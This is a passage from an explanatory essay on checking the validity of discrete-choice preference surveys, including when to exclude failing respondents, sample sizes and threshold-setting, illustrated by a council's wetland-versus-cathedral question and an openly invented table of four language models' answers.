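The last check is whether the answers predict behaviour outside the survey, such as donations or volunteering. *Six Tests for Assessing the Validity and Reliability of a Discrete-Choice Experiment* (Janssen and Bridges, 2016) includes external validity in its list of tests, along with repeating the survey later. The council should choose a behaviour that the preference ought to affect, since a resident who favours the wetland may be too frail to plant reeds.

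### Whether to exclude people who fail

Researchers often delete the answers of people who fail a check. In *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, Lancsar and Louviere (2006) warn that this can remove valid preferences, make the sample unrepresentative and weaken the statistical analysis. Researchers who delete these answers may be imposing preferences while claiming to investigate them.

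Suppose 1,000 residents answer a series of questions in which the sizes of the marsh and the roof vary, and 300 of them always choose the marsh. A researcher may decide that these 300 ignored the sizes and exclude them. In the council's main question, 300 of the other 700 residents prefer the marsh and 400 prefer the cathedral. The marsh therefore wins by 600 to 400 if everyone is counted, but loses by 300 to 400 after the exclusion. Some of the excluded residents may have been clicking without reading, but others may care so much about wildlife that none of the roof sizes offered would change their minds.

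Asking people for their reasons helps to tell meaningful comparisons from meaningless ones. In *Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific?*, 8 of 274 people chose a plainly worse health programme. One of them had picked the more expensive option because it "costs less", so he seems to have misread the figures. He also refused to answer another question because "young children and young adults are equally important" and he "could not make a decision". Excluding him as irrational would have removed one of the few people who openly reported a tie or a missing ranking.

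Several studies keep people who fail the checks in their analysis. In one of these, the study of medication, 91% of people passed the test by choosing a plainly better option, and refitting the model without the others made no difference to the estimates. Johnston and colleagues recommend comparing results with and without protest answers and outliers, since researchers often have no clear rule for identifying them. MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?*, suggest treating a failure as an unexpected answer that needs further investigation.

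A failed comprehension check is different. If a resident ticked the wetland option thinking it meant draining the marsh, counting her vote for the wetland doesn't respect her preference. The council should explain the question, ask her again, and report the result both with and without her original answer.

### Four verdicts on the wetland and the cathedral

Suppose we ask four language models to choose between restoring 40 hectares of marsh and repairing 40 metres of cathedral roof. Each model answers every question many times, in separate conversations. These results are invented:

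| Check | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question correctly | 97% | 96% | 98% | 41% |
| Picks the marsh when it is listed first / second | 88% / 86% | 91% / 9% | 89% / 87% | 74% / 38% |
| Picks 40 hectares over 20 | 99% | 98% | 99% | 63% |
| Held-out accuracy for invented projects | 54% | 52% | 55% | – |
| Most common answer with an opt-out | Marsh (84%) | "Equal" (90%) | "Can't rank" (81%) | – |
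| The same, with one more hectare | Marsh (85%) | Marsh (92%) | "Can't rank" (80%) | – |
| Sizes at which it mostly opts out | About 25 hectares | 40 hectares only | 20 to 80 hectares | – |
| Picks the marsh across ten rewordings | 82–90% | 46–54% | 83–91% | – |
| Held-out accuracy for real projects | 93% | 91% | 92% | – |
| Can't rank a combined project against either one | 4% | 3% | 77% | – |
| Share of a donation it gives to the marsh | 80% | 50% | 52% | – |
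| Verdict | Ranked | Indifferent | Unranked | Not understood |

(The figures for rewordings average over both orders.)

We stop testing Model 4 after the third check. It usually misstates the question and often chooses a smaller marsh over a larger one, so we should rewrite the question before asking it anything else.

Model 2 picks whichever project comes first. We can call it indifferent because it usually answers "equal" at 40 hectares but chooses the marsh at 41. If it had kept answering "equal" at 41, 50 and 60 hectares, we would have needed another explanation.

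Models 1 and 3 give almost identical forced choices, even across rewordings and held-out pairs. A researcher who used only forced choices would conclude that they have the same preference. When they can opt out, Model 1 still picks the marsh, while Model 3 usually answers that it can't rank the projects, even as the marsh grows from 20 to 80 hectares. Model 3 almost always picks the larger of two marshes, so it isn't overlooking the difference in size.

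The evidence for "unranked" would be weaker if Model 3 also opted out when choosing between 40 hectares and 20, because we would then suspect that it tends to opt out whatever the options. The donation adds some support, because Model 3's apparent preference for the marsh disappears when we ask for a donation instead of a tick.

A verdict of "ranked" means only that Model 1 ranks the projects now. The man who saw the heron might get the same verdict an hour after filling in the form. To learn whether he had a view beforehand, the council would have to vary what people see before the question or ask again some months later.

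The council also can't apply these rules to its overall totals. If half the residents firmly prefer the wetland and half firmly prefer the cathedral, the total will be an even split, and one more hectare will hardly change it. The residents will then look as if they can't rank the two, though every one of them can. Few of them will use the opt-out, which distinguishes them from residents who have no ranking.

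### Cost, sample size and who sets the thresholds

Checks on language models are easy to repeat but can still be expensive. Ajayi and colleagues needed 4,200 answers to test one outcome at seven levels of quality, which came to about 420,000 answers for each model. At a temperature of 0, it would be better to spend that money on new wordings than on repeats.

People get tired, so each check takes the place of another question. If 3 of 12 questions are checks and the other 9 are equally informative, the margins of error grow by about 15%, since √(12/9) is about 1.15. The council could ask about understanding in focus groups and then give each resident only a few of the remaining checks, chosen at random.

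Comparing two versions of the form requires a large sample. If 50% of residents would choose the wetland on one version and 60% on the other, the council needs about 390 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the difference is only 5 percentage points, it needs nearly 1,600 per version. One extra hectare may change even fewer answers, so it is better to ask the same person about both sizes.

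MacDonald and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed standard for how many failures make someone's answers unusable. The Ugandan study considered failure rates of 3% to 8% well within the acceptable range. *Incentivizing Rural Work Preferences Among Specialist Physicians* accepted a pilot result in which 30 of 42 people (71%) chose the plainly better option. If that question had two options, we would expect the same result from a group in which 57% guessed and the rest answered correctly. With only 42 people, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 83%.

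A threshold should depend on what the council plans to do with the answers. The council can tolerate some guessing if it only wants a rough idea of which project is more popular, because guessing mostly brings the totals closer together. To calculate how many metres of roof are worth a hectare of marsh, it needs people to respond reliably to the amounts.

Whoever sets the thresholds can influence the result, especially if they have already seen the answers. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their plans in advance and invite others to look for weaknesses in the evaluation. The council could ask the local wildlife trust and the dean of the cathedral to agree on the checks, the pass marks and what to do about people who fail before it sends out the first form, when neither would know which thresholds would help their side.
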